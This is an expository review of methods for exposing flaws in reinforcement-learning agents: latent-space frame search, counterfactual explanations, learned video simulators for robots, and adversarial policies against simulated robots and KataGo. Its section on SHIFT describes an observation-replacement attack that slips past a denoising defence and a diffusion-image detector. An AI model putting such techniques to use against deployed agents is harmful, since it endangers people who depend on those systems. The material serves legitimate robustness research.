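The researchers let the agent play, with a random action one time in ten, and collected 10,000 frames. On these they trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder *f* turns a frame *s* into a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each of 100 latent coordinates. The decoder *g* picks a random point *μ* + *σz*, where *z* is noise, and draws a frame *ŝ* from it. Training minimizes

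*L*(*s*) = *L*ₚ(*s*) + *ηL*ₐ(*s*) + *λ* KL(*f*(*s*), *N*(0, *I*))

with *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 0.0001.

*L*ₚ is the reconstruction error, Σ *w*ᵢ(*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)², summed over pixels. The weight *w*ᵢ comes from a saliency map and is larger for pixels that strongly affect the agent's output. Without these weights, small objects tend to disappear from the reconstruction. An Atari frame in this study has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so if the ball in Pong covers four of them, an ordinary autoencoder can omit it and still reconstruct more than 99.9% of the pixels correctly.

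*L*ₐ is the perception loss, ‖*A*(*s*) − *A*(*ŝ*)‖², where *A* is the agent's output, such as its estimated value for each action. The loss is small when the agent responds to the reconstruction *ŝ* much as it does to the original state *s*.

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate it equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − ln *σ*² − 1). When *σ* = 1, this is 0 at *μ* = 0 and 4.5 at *μ* = 3. Because the codes of recorded frames lie in a known region, a search can start from a random point in it.

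### Choosing a target

After training, the weights of the state model and the agent stay fixed. The search adjusts the latent parameters *x* = (*μ*, *σ*) to minimize

*E*(*x*) = *T*(*π*(*g*(*x*, *z*))) + *αR*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*, *z*) is the decoded frame and *π* is the agent's output for it. As in Nguyen and colleagues' search through a generator's codes, the gradient passes back through both networks. The regularizer *R* is the same divergence as in training, and *α* sets its weight. The researcher chooses the target function *T* according to what she wants to find. For frames in which the agent gives braking a high value, she sets *T* to minus that value.

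To find frames in which every action looks bad, Rupprecht and colleagues minimize a soft maximum of the action values *q*:

*T*⁻(*q*) = Σ *q*ᵢ*e*^(*βq*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(*βq*ᵢ)

This is a weighted average in which the highest values count most, and a larger *β* brings it closer to the true maximum. Suppose *β* = 1 and a driving agent gives braking a value of 3, holding its speed 1 and accelerating −2. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.14, so the weights are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and

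*T*⁻ = 0.876 × 3 + 0.118 × 1 + 0.006 × (−2) = 2.73

A soft minimum works the same way with the lowest values counting most, and the difference between the two measures how much the choice of action matters. Here are the results for three invented situations:

| Situation | Brake, hold, accelerate | Soft maximum | Soft minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 3, 1, −2 | 2.73 | −1.83 | 4.56 |
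| Crash unavoidable | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Open road | 3, 4, 4 | 3.84 | 3.42 | 0.42 |

A search for hopeless frames ranks the unavoidable crash first because it has the lowest soft maximum. A search for safe frames ranks the open road first because it has the highest soft minimum, and a search for critical frames ranks the pedestrian first because it has the largest difference between the soft maximum and soft minimum. The search minimizes *E*, so the soft minimum and the difference each need a minus sign, which the paper's formulas omit.

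### Playing on reconstructed frames

To test their state models, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only reconstructions of the real frames. If the reconstructions contain everything an agent uses, its score should not change. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions by an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
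| The same with saliency weights | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| The same with the perception loss too | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The two additions restored the agent's full score in Pong, but in Q\*bert the agent lost half of its score even with the full method. The Q\*bert state model therefore omits or distorts something the agent needs, which makes the frames it generates less reliable.

This test covers only reconstructions of frames from the game. A search can reach latent codes that match no recorded frame, and a good test score does not guarantee that the decoder produces valid frames from those codes. Image quality is even weaker evidence. The state model for Montezuma's Revenge produced reasonable images even though the agent had not learned to play, so their clarity came from the state model.

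### Flaws in two agents

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, the researchers searched for frames in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many of the frames for every action showed very little oxygen, even though the only sensible action then is to move up. They concluded that the agent had not learned to resurface, and when they ran it, suffocation was the main cause of death. They concede that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but reviewing a handful of generated ones is much easier. Counting the causes of death in recorded games would also have revealed the flaw.

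Researchers trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then searched for frames in which the agent expected a low return. The frames they found suggested that the agent took account of traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid pedestrians. When they tested it among distracted pedestrians, who looked at their phones and stepped into the road, it ran people over.

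Running the agents confirmed both flaws. This check mattered more in the driving case, where the only evidence from the pictures was the absence of pedestrian collisions. A search may fail to find these collisions because the agent does not give them a low value, or because the state model cannot draw them. If the model learned from the same streets as the agent, its training data contained few people in front of a moving car. The saliency weights make the problem worse, because an agent that ignores pedestrians gives their pixels little weight, so the state model is trained only weakly to draw them accurately. Passing a few frames with a pedestrian in the road through the encoder and decoder would help distinguish the two explanations.

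A search on another driving agent produced frames in which the agent braked on an empty road. The researchers call this a flaw too, but do not report seeing it when they ran the agent.

### New frames and reachable frames

State models are useful partly because they can generate situations missing from the recording. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated driving frame with the most similar training frame, and counted a pixel as different if one of its colour values differed by at least 25%. In 73% of the generated frames, more than a fifth of the pixels were different. In a Seaquest example, the training frame with the target score closest to the generated frame's showed the submarine in a comparable position but the enemies elsewhere.

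These comparisons show that the frames are new, but not that the agent can reach them. In the 5×5 grid, the agent that always goes straight produces only five different frames. Images of the agent in the top right corner, of the agent in the top left corner, and of two agents are all new, but only the first is reachable, and the third matches no state. The pixel count does not distinguish these cases, and it would also count sufficiently blurred copies of training frames as new.

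The perception loss compares only the agent's outputs, so it does not solve this problem. For example, the braking controller computes 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ from two speed sensors, so its output is 0.5 when both read 0.5. A reconstruction with readings of 0.6 and 0.61 gives 6.6 − 6.1 = 0.5, so the perception loss is zero even though both readings are wrong and no longer agree. Likewise, if a reconstructed image is missing a ball, a faint pattern could keep the agent's output the same, though a person would see no ball. The reconstruction error limits such substitutions only where the saliency weights are large.

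Other impossible frames would also look plausible to a person. In the game Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A frame with one brick missing from the middle of an otherwise complete wall looks normal, but the ball could not have reached that brick without removing others first. Motion between frames poses a similar problem. The driving agents received four or eight frames at a time, and the training loss contains no separate rule about how objects move, so the state model can learn this only by imitating recorded sequences.

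### Counterfactual states

Some researchers begin with a recorded frame and look for a small change that would make the agent act differently. If the agent moves left in the original frame but right with one enemy removed, that enemy probably influenced its choice. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, call the altered frame a counterfactual state.

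The generator draws a frame from a 16-number summary of the original frame and a set of action probabilities. Training removes from the summary whatever would let another network predict the agent's action, so the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. To find probabilities for a new action, the method searches a latent space built from the agent's own activations. Simply setting the new action's probability to 1 could produce poor images, because the agent rarely outputs probabilities like that.

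Moving through a latent space has its own risk. Training controls what a decoder draws at the codes of real frames, but the space between those codes can contain "holes" where it draws nonsense. Halfway between the codes of two grid frames, for instance, a decoder might draw two grey agents instead of one white one. Olson and colleagues reduce this risk with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which re-encodes the agent's activations so that their codes follow a chosen, compact distribution. If *c* is the original frame's code in this space, the search for a new code *u* minimizes

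‖*u* − *c*‖² + log(1 − *p*(*u*))

where *p*(*u*) is the probability of the desired action. Suppose this probability is 10% at the start, which gives a total of log 0.9 = −0.11. A move with squared length 0.1 that raises it to 60% lowers the total to 0.1 + log 0.4 = −0.82. Going on to a squared length of 0.5 for a probability of 70% gives −0.70, so the search prefers the shorter move.

The latent space still seems to have holes or similar flaws. One generated Seaquest frame showed two submarines, although no training frame did. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a frame from this method that is supposed to explain why an agent would move left in Ms. Pac-Man, but the player's character is missing.

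Olson and colleagues had thirty people play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00 and frames from a simplified generator 1.93. The difference between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but with so few raters, this does not show that the two are equally convincing. The ratings also measure only how the frames look.

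### Unreal frames that helped people

In a second study, 60 people tried to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship but scored about as well as the normal one. Everyone first watched both agents play. Half then saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw real frames chosen from 25 million recorded steps. Each real frame was the closest one in the agent's latent space where the agent had chosen a different action.

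| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw before seeing the explanations, and guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time. The success rate was 63% with generated frames and 47% with recorded ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even with 25 million steps to choose from, the nearest recorded frame often differed from the original in many ways at once, with enemies added or removed or the whole game restarted. Generated frames stayed closer to the original, so people could see which change mattered, and in this task that helped more than using real frames.

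The result is weaker evidence about why the agent acts. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) gave Olson's counterfactual states back to the agents and found that the agents took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. For the two Space Invaders agents, the figures were 18% and 17%. People could still recognise the flawed agent because its ship never moved in any of the generated frames, and they could notice this even if the frames did not change the agent's action.

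Huber's team treats the problem as translation between groups of images. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a generator to turn frames from one group into frames from another, as image software turns horses into zebras. The training loss has three parts, which reward frames that look real, frames that a classifier assigns to the new action, and translations that restore the original frame when reversed. The agents chose the intended action, from five or six possible actions, on 46% to 70% of the generated frames. Removing duplicate frames and balancing the groups raised the rate for one agent from 45% to 59%.

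In their user study, people had to say which objects mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They averaged 0.8 out of three points with the original frames alone, 1.18 with Olson's method added and 1.65 with the new method. Despite the better scores, they were no better at choosing the right agent for a given goal and no more satisfied with the explanations. Several complained about visual artefacts.

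The action rates have a weakness because these agents receive four consecutive frames but the generator makes only one, which Huber and colleagues repeated four times. The agent therefore saw a game in which nothing moved, even if the single frame was perfect. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) criticise this in *SAFE-RL* and generate all four frames together. They also penalise changes outside the regions that a saliency map marks as important. This penalty makes the changes easier to interpret, but it relies on the saliency map being right.

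Later methods make more use of how the environment changes. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a network on reversed recordings to predict an earlier state from a later state and the action between them. The network can then generate an image of the state the agent should have been in to take the action a user wanted. In a study with 70 people, these images significantly improved understanding of why an agent had failed to make coffee in a small game world. The conditions favoured the method because the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to fixed layouts, so the state the agent needed was close to one it had often seen. Other work, including *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes the agent's sequence of actions instead of generating a new state.

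### Convincing observations of the wrong state

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that replaces an agent's observations with generated frames while the environment continues from the true state. For example, a car might approach a crossing with a pedestrian on it while its controller receives an image of an empty crossing.

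A diffusion model trained on recorded play generates each frame from the preceding frames and actions. One gradient steers it toward frames that lead the agent to choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second gradient lowers the frame's reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on real frames, which should keep the result realistic.

Sun and colleagues call a state valid if it is reachable with the threshold *α* set to zero. Checking validity directly is infeasible, so they define looser properties and then approximate those.

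| Property | Definition | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Close to some valid state | Error when the autoencoder reconstructs the frame |
| Consistent with history | The nearest valid state could follow the last few observations | Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames: how far brightness would have to move to turn one into the next |
| Faithful to the true trajectory | Recent observations are close to the true states | Two standard scores of image similarity, SSIM and LPIPS |

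In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, SHIFT cut an undefended agent's score from 34.1 to 1.2 when it generated every frame from the true history. Against an agent with a strong defence, the same version reduced the score to 21.8, and a version that continues its own false history reduced it to 10.6. Strong pixel noise left the defended agent's score at 29.0. The defence removes noise, so it does not help when the false frame is clean and shows a different situation.

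The evidence that the frames are realistic is less convincing. SHIFT's reconstruction error was about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for weak pixel noise, but the autoencoder used to measure this error had also steered SHIFT's search, so the low error is partly a result of optimizing for it.

The measure of history has a more basic problem, because it rewards any sequence that changes little. Repeating one frame would score a perfect zero, although the cars in Freeway keep moving. Rotating every frame by one degree scored 0.80 thousandths, slightly better than the two versions of SHIFT, which scored 0.89 and 0.84 thousandths. The similarity scores also miss errors that can change what the agent should do, because one small object hardly affects an average over the whole image. The version that uses the true history scored 0.9990 on SSIM, where 1 means identical, even though it can insert a car that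 isn't there.

Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a detector of images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of the diffusion model's ordinary frames but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. They suspect that steering the frames toward bad actions pushes them away from what the diffusion model normally produces. If so, the steering that keeps this detector from flagging the frames also weakens the prior meant to keep them realistic.

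They describe a "trilemma" in which existing attacks achieve at most two of three goals: changing the meaning, staying consistent with the history, and staying faithful to the true trajectory. In some environments, part of this conflict is unavoidable. If the last few frames and actions completely determine the next frame, only the true frame is consistent with the true history. Any change in meaning then breaks consistency, unless the attacker has already falsified the history.

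When a realistic false frame causes a collision, it is also unclear whether the agent failed. An empty crossing is a reachable state, and driving on is the right response to it. The collision shows that the car depends on a camera feed an attacker can replace, but not that the policy ignores pedestrians it can see.

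## Searching whole episodes in a learned simulator

A state model generates a single frame or a short stack of frames. Searching it can show what an agent responds to at one moment, but not how the agent's earlier actions led to that moment. To search for whole episodes, researchers also need a model of how the environment changes when the agent acts.

### Memory outside the agent

An agent can store information in its surroundings. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple maze. A grass or sand tile at the entrance indicates whether the reward is to the left or the right at the far end of a wide corridor. One agent had no internal memory and could see only one tile around itself. It still went the correct way in about 98% of runs, because it walked along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand,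 and then turned toward the wall it was following.

The researchers then pushed the agent without internal memory to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. It now found the reward in 11% of runs after grass and 0.4% after sand, while an agent with internal memory still succeeded in 99.6%. After the push, the agent without memory sees a wall that it often follows and turns the way it always does there, so no single frame would have revealed the difference. Only the sequence from tile to wall to turn shows that the agent uses the wall in place of memory.

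Agents can come to rely on such cues without anyone designing them to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13×13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 weights per action than an agent that could not see it earned with 64. The path also points to the goal, so it may have helped by guiding the agent rather than by serving as memory, but they report that a trail the agent itself leaves can have the same effect. If a search generates frames in which the trail flickers or the agent jumps between walls, it destroys the information the agent relies on.

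### An agent inside a simulator

When an agent presses a switch and then sees a light come on, its action has changed its later activations through the environment, although no connection inside the network joins the two. To search for an episode by gradient ascent, a researcher needs a gradient for every step in such a chain, and most environments do not supply one. For example, a game engine computes the next frame, but not how that frame would change if the action were slightly different.

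In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues replaced the environment with a neural network, which does have gradients. The project, which Lee Sharkey presented, studied an agent trained on CoinRun. Its write-up, *Saliency as causality*, is an unfinished draft whose key statistics are missing, so its results are best read as a demonstration of the method.

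The learned simulator is a variational autoencoder for episodes instead of frames. A latent vector *z* sets the simulator's starting state *e*₀, and the decoder then repeats three steps:

*o*ₜ = *D*(*e*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ),  *e*ₜ₊₁ = *S*(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The network *D* draws a frame, the agent *π* chooses an action, and *S*, a recurrent network with 1,024 units, updates the state. (The agent also has its own memory, which the formula omits.) The agent is part of the decoder, but its weights stay frozen, so training changes only the simulator. A simulator trained this way might learn only how one agent usually plays. To check, the researchers swapped in an untrained agent and a program that always jumped right, and the simulated game still behaved roughly as it should.

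A search can now adjust *z* to change anything that happens later in the episode. The team searched for episodes with high or low value estimates, for chosen sequences of actions, and for episodes that strongly activated one unit in the agent's memory. They also searched for a fall in expected value, by minimizing

*T*(*z*) = (average value in the second half) − (average value in the first half)

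Suppose the value estimates in a four-step episode are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first half averages 0.9 and the second half 0.3, so *T* is −0.6. An episode with poor prospects throughout, with an estimate of 0.1 at every step, has a *T* of 0. The search therefore selects for episodes in which something goes wrong unexpectedly, which a search over single frames cannot identify.

Most single units in the agent's memory remained hard to interpret. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds directions along which many units vary together, and searched for episodes that moved the memory in those directions. The results looked more meaningful to them, but the draft has the placeholder "XYZ" in place of the list of features.

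They also tried to control the agent by changing its memory. Whenever the memory was about to move in the direction associated with buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. They report that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is a good test because it checks a prediction about behaviour, but the death rates with and without the swap are among the missing statistics.

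The researchers also made the simulated game simpler than the real one by making all backgrounds black, which rules out errors like mistaking part of the background for a coin. In the simulation, the agent always took its most probable action. If that action has a 90% probability at each of 20 steps, real play from the same start would follow the generated sequence only about 12% of the time.

Some simulated episodes continued after the agent reached the coin, although the real game ends there. A search for episodes in which the value estimate falls could exploit this error. The estimate should be high just before the agent reaches the coin and may drop once the coin is gone, so the search might return a sudden setback that cannot happen in the real game.

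### Small errors over many steps

The CoinRun team thought better architectures would produce better simulators. Current simulators, built from large video generators, can depict real robots at work. But even a good simulator becomes unreliable over a long episode. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being invalid, for example because an object vanishes, and an episode is valid only if all its steps are. The proportion of valid episodes after *n* steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. To keep 90% of 100-step episodes valid, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step.

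This calculation treats errors as independent, but one error tends to cause others. During training, a simulator usually predicts the next frame from recorded frames. When it runs by itself, it predicts from its own output, so a slightly misshapen cup becomes part of the input for the next frame.

An obvious remedy is to train the simulator on its own output, but Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboWorld* that this can weaken the link between actions and their results. Suppose the generated cup is two centimetres to the left of the recorded one. The recorded gripper movement should now miss it, yet the recording used as the correct answer still shows a successful grasp. Jeon and colleagues therefore mix slightly imperfect generated frames with frames from the recording.

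Generating fewer steps also limits accumulated error. *WoVR* (2026) starts episodes close to decisive moments, such as when a gripper touches an object. With a 1% chance of error per step, 82% of episodes that start 20 steps before that moment reach it without an error, compared with 37% of those that start 100 steps before. If the starting frame comes from a recording, everything before it is also known to be possible.

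### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

Error rates measured on random episodes understate the problem for a search. Suppose a realistic crash occurs in one episode in 1,000, and simulator errors produce a false crash in one in 100. A researcher who keeps only the crashes then gets about ten false ones for every realistic one. Optimization can make the ratio worse, because it moves toward whatever raises the score, including errors that random sampling would almost never produce.

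Researchers who train policies inside learned simulators face the same problem. *WoVR* reports that accumulated errors can produce episodes that look successful, and that training then steers the policy toward them. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalizes segments with severe errors to keep the policy from exploiting them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits, so the problem grows as the policy changes.

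Simulators can also hide real failures. Most recordings of robots show tasks going well, so a simulator trained on them may show success whatever the robot does. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. The 12 simulator configurations they tested showed the failure in between 12.8% and 87.2% of cases.

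Further training on mostly successful recordings lowered the share of failures that one simulator depicted as failures from 48.7% to 23.1%, while its completion rate for ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%. Part of the decline may be less alarming than it looks, because a simulator that can barely depict success will also rarely depict a false success. But after the training, the simulator turned about three quarters of the failures into successes, and a search for failures would have to overcome that tendency.

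### Steering a simulator toward failure

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for failures while trying to avoid invented ones. Their simulators are video diffusion models. Once the starting frames and the robot's actions are fixed, the initial noise alone determines what happens, such as whether coffee beans spill from an open bag. The method adjusts the noise to raise

log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

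where the probabilities come from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, when asked whether the video shows the described failure.

Other terms in the objective keep the noise typical. The noise for their robot simulator is a vector of 57,600 random numbers, whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always within 2 of √57,600 = 240. The simulator learned from noise of this kind and may produce nonsense from anything else, so one penalty keeps the length near 240. Two more discourage correlations and repeating patterns among the numbers.

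Seo and colleagues tested the method on a toy car whose dynamics they knew exactly. At each step, the car had a 20% chance of steering the opposite way from its command. For 5,000 random starts and action sequences, they worked out whether the car could enter a forbidden circle, then checked whether the search found a way in. The full method found most of the possible failures and seldom reported one when the car was safe. Without the penalties, it often generated failures that could not happen. Sampling ten random videos instead avoided most false alarms but missed many possible failures. Because the correct answers were known, the test gives unusually clear evidence that a search exploits a simulator's errors unless something prevents it.

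On real robot tasks, the method detected 94% of failures, compared with 54% for random generation. But all 100 test recordings showed failures, so the test did not measure false alarms. In a few other examples, the search did not make sticky sweets spill from an open bag or coffee spill from a closed one. The researchers also used the method to give less weight to risky demonstrations when training a robot policy. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, which suggests that many of the failures the method found were informative.

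Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the simulator's learned distribution supports it, but such an outcome may be physically impossible. A simulator can also fail to generate outcomes that are possible. A driving simulator that had not trained on collisions could not generate them even when steered, so a search that finds no crash may only reflect the lack of collisions in the training data.

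The method also fixes the robot's actions in advance. A generated spill shows that those actions might make the beans spill, but a robot that saw the beans start to slide might level the bag. The CoinRun simulator could represent such a reaction because the agent chose each action after seeing the latest generated frame.

### Ranking robot policies

Recent work on robots also lets the policy react to generated frames, mostly to predict which policies will do best. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements. The paper compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, although the success rates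 it predicted were lower than the real ones.

The team then edited the first frame to change the background, add a soft toy, or introduce a new object for the robot to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least and new objects the most. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, but it comes from only a handful of conditions.

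They also searched for dangerous behaviour, using edited scenes that contained hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, which is much stronger evidence than the videos alone. They present these as examples and don't report how often a predicted danger turns out to be real. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

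*RoboWorld* runs longer and scores episodes automatically. Jeon and colleagues started 30-second episodes from the first frames of real trials in RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies. Over 4,186 episodes with eight policies, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.970.

The scoring system helps explain why the rankings are so good despite the simulator's obvious faults. Objects often fell apart or changed shape when the robot touched them. A vision-language model scored each episode from 0 to 5, and an episode in which the simulator failed at the moment of contact could still get 3. A policy therefore earned credit for reaching the right object, even if the simulator couldn't show what happened next. Counting only complete successes lowered the ranking correlation to 0.922. In a sample of about 100 episodes, the vision-language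 model's scores were about one point higher than people's, but an error that raises every policy's score equally doesn't change their order.

The researchers also edited the starting frames to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. Scores in the edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the original RoboArena results, which shows that the ranking was stable when the scenery changed. Nobody ran the robots in those places, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would be correct there.

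### Right rankings, wrong failures

Choromanski and colleagues used their generated videos to explain failures as well as to count them. When they told a policy to move an unfamiliar object, it often reached for a familiar one instead, such as a banana in place of a pink brush. A simulator's good rankings are not enough to support such an explanation. In this invented example, a simulator ranks three policies perfectly:

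| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 20%, all while grasping | 30%, all while placing |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40%, all while grasping | 50%, all while placing |
| C | 40% | 30% | 60%, all while grasping | 70%, all while placing |

The correlation between real and simulated success is exactly 1, because success rates depend only on the total number of failures. Someone choosing a policy would correctly pick A, but someone trying to improve A would work on placing objects, which A already does without fail.

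In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in seven learned simulators. Their main tests used 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that served as the reference. They ran five policies 50 times on each task in the reference and in the learned simulators. Experts then labelled each failure by type (wrong plan or badly executed action) and by the stage at which it occurred.

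The simulator that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference on that measure, but only 0.052 on the stage at which policies failed. Running the reference a second time gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance variation does not explain the simulator's lower correlations. The simulators' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two runs of the reference differed by 6 points.

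In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing it in 16%. In a simulator called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping.

Zhang and colleagues also examined small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of the seven simulators tested, four predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the changes predicted by the seven simulators were too small.

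That last figure exaggerates the bias somewhat because the researchers chose pairs with large changes. When the true change is from 100% to 0%, any error makes the predicted change too small. The direction of the change is a fairer test. Even the best simulator for each kind of change got the direction right in only 59% of pairs when an object was rotated, 69% when it was moved and 76% when its size changed. Repeated reference runs agreed in at least 95% of pairs.

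These correlations are much lower than *RoboWorld*'s, partly because the two studies measure different things. Jeon and colleagues combined thousands of episodes from many tasks into one score per policy, so errors that favoured a policy in one task could cancel errors that hurt it in another. Their correlation rose as they added trials. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task and then averaged them, so errors had less chance to cancel. They also tested neither *RoboWorld* nor the Veo simulator, which may reproduce failures better. But an explanation of why an agent failed usually concerns one task and one situation, so errors cannot cancel across tasks.

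## Searching inside the environment's own simulator

A search can avoid the errors of a learned simulator by running in the environment's own simulator. The search sets only what can vary in the environment, such as the starting state, the actions of other players and the noise in a sensor. The simulator computes the rest, including what the agent observes. If the search makes only permitted choices, every result comes with a trajectory that leads to it.

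In the 5×5 grid, 69 different runs are possible from the usual start. Together they visit exactly the 19 reachable cells, so a search over runs can't return an unreachable cell or an image with two agents.

### An opponent trained to win

*Adversarial Policies* used this kind of search on simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker to beat it.

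Freezing the runner turns a game for two players into a problem for one. If *T* gives the probability of each next state after both players act, the blocker's environment is

*T*_b(*s*, *a*_b) = *T*(*s*, *a*_b, *a*_r), with *a*_r drawn from *π*_r(*s*)

where *a*_b is the blocker's action and *a*_r is the action that the runner's policy *π*_r chooses in state *s*. The blocker learned by trial and error, with a reward only at the end of each game, so the researchers needed no access to the runner's weights or gradients. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

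The blocker from the original training won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being near enough to touch it.

The method worked less well in other games. In a sumo match, where a player who falls loses, the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of their games, less often than they lost to ordinary opponents. Four-legged sumo robots were much harder to beat. The researchers had predicted this because the opponent controls only 15 of a four-legged robot's inputs, compared with 24 of a humanoid's. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

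### Hiding the opponent

The new blocker might have won by getting in the runner's way or by affecting what the runner observed. To find out which, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position, then played both blockers against this "masked" runner.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
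|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| New | 86% | 1% or less |

Seeing the original blocker helped the runner, but seeing the new one made it lose. The new blocker's posture therefore mattered only because the runner observed it. The masked observations, which show the blocker at its starting position while it moves around the field, cannot occur in ordinary play. They are still informative because they remove one possible cause of the runner's falls without changing the game's physics.

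The researchers also compared the victims' activations across opponents. At each step they recorded 128 activations from the victim's policy network. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, to activations from games against a normal opponent. Among the other games, those against the new opponents produced the activations with the lowest likelihood under this model.

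An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely but won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar activations alone do not explain the runner's defeats. The search had found particular unfamiliar situations in which the runner acted badly.

Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then repeated the search and found another blocker that won at least as often as the first, by lying down in the runner's path and tripping it. They were somewhat encouraged, because the runner now lost to physical contact rather than the mere sight of its opponent.

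### Legal play against Go programs

A stronger agent might not have this weakness, since the simulated robots played worse than people would. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Before each move, KataGo uses a neural network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it explores.

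The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict replies when looking ahead. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, training began with earlier versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against KataGo without the added rule, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

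The adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

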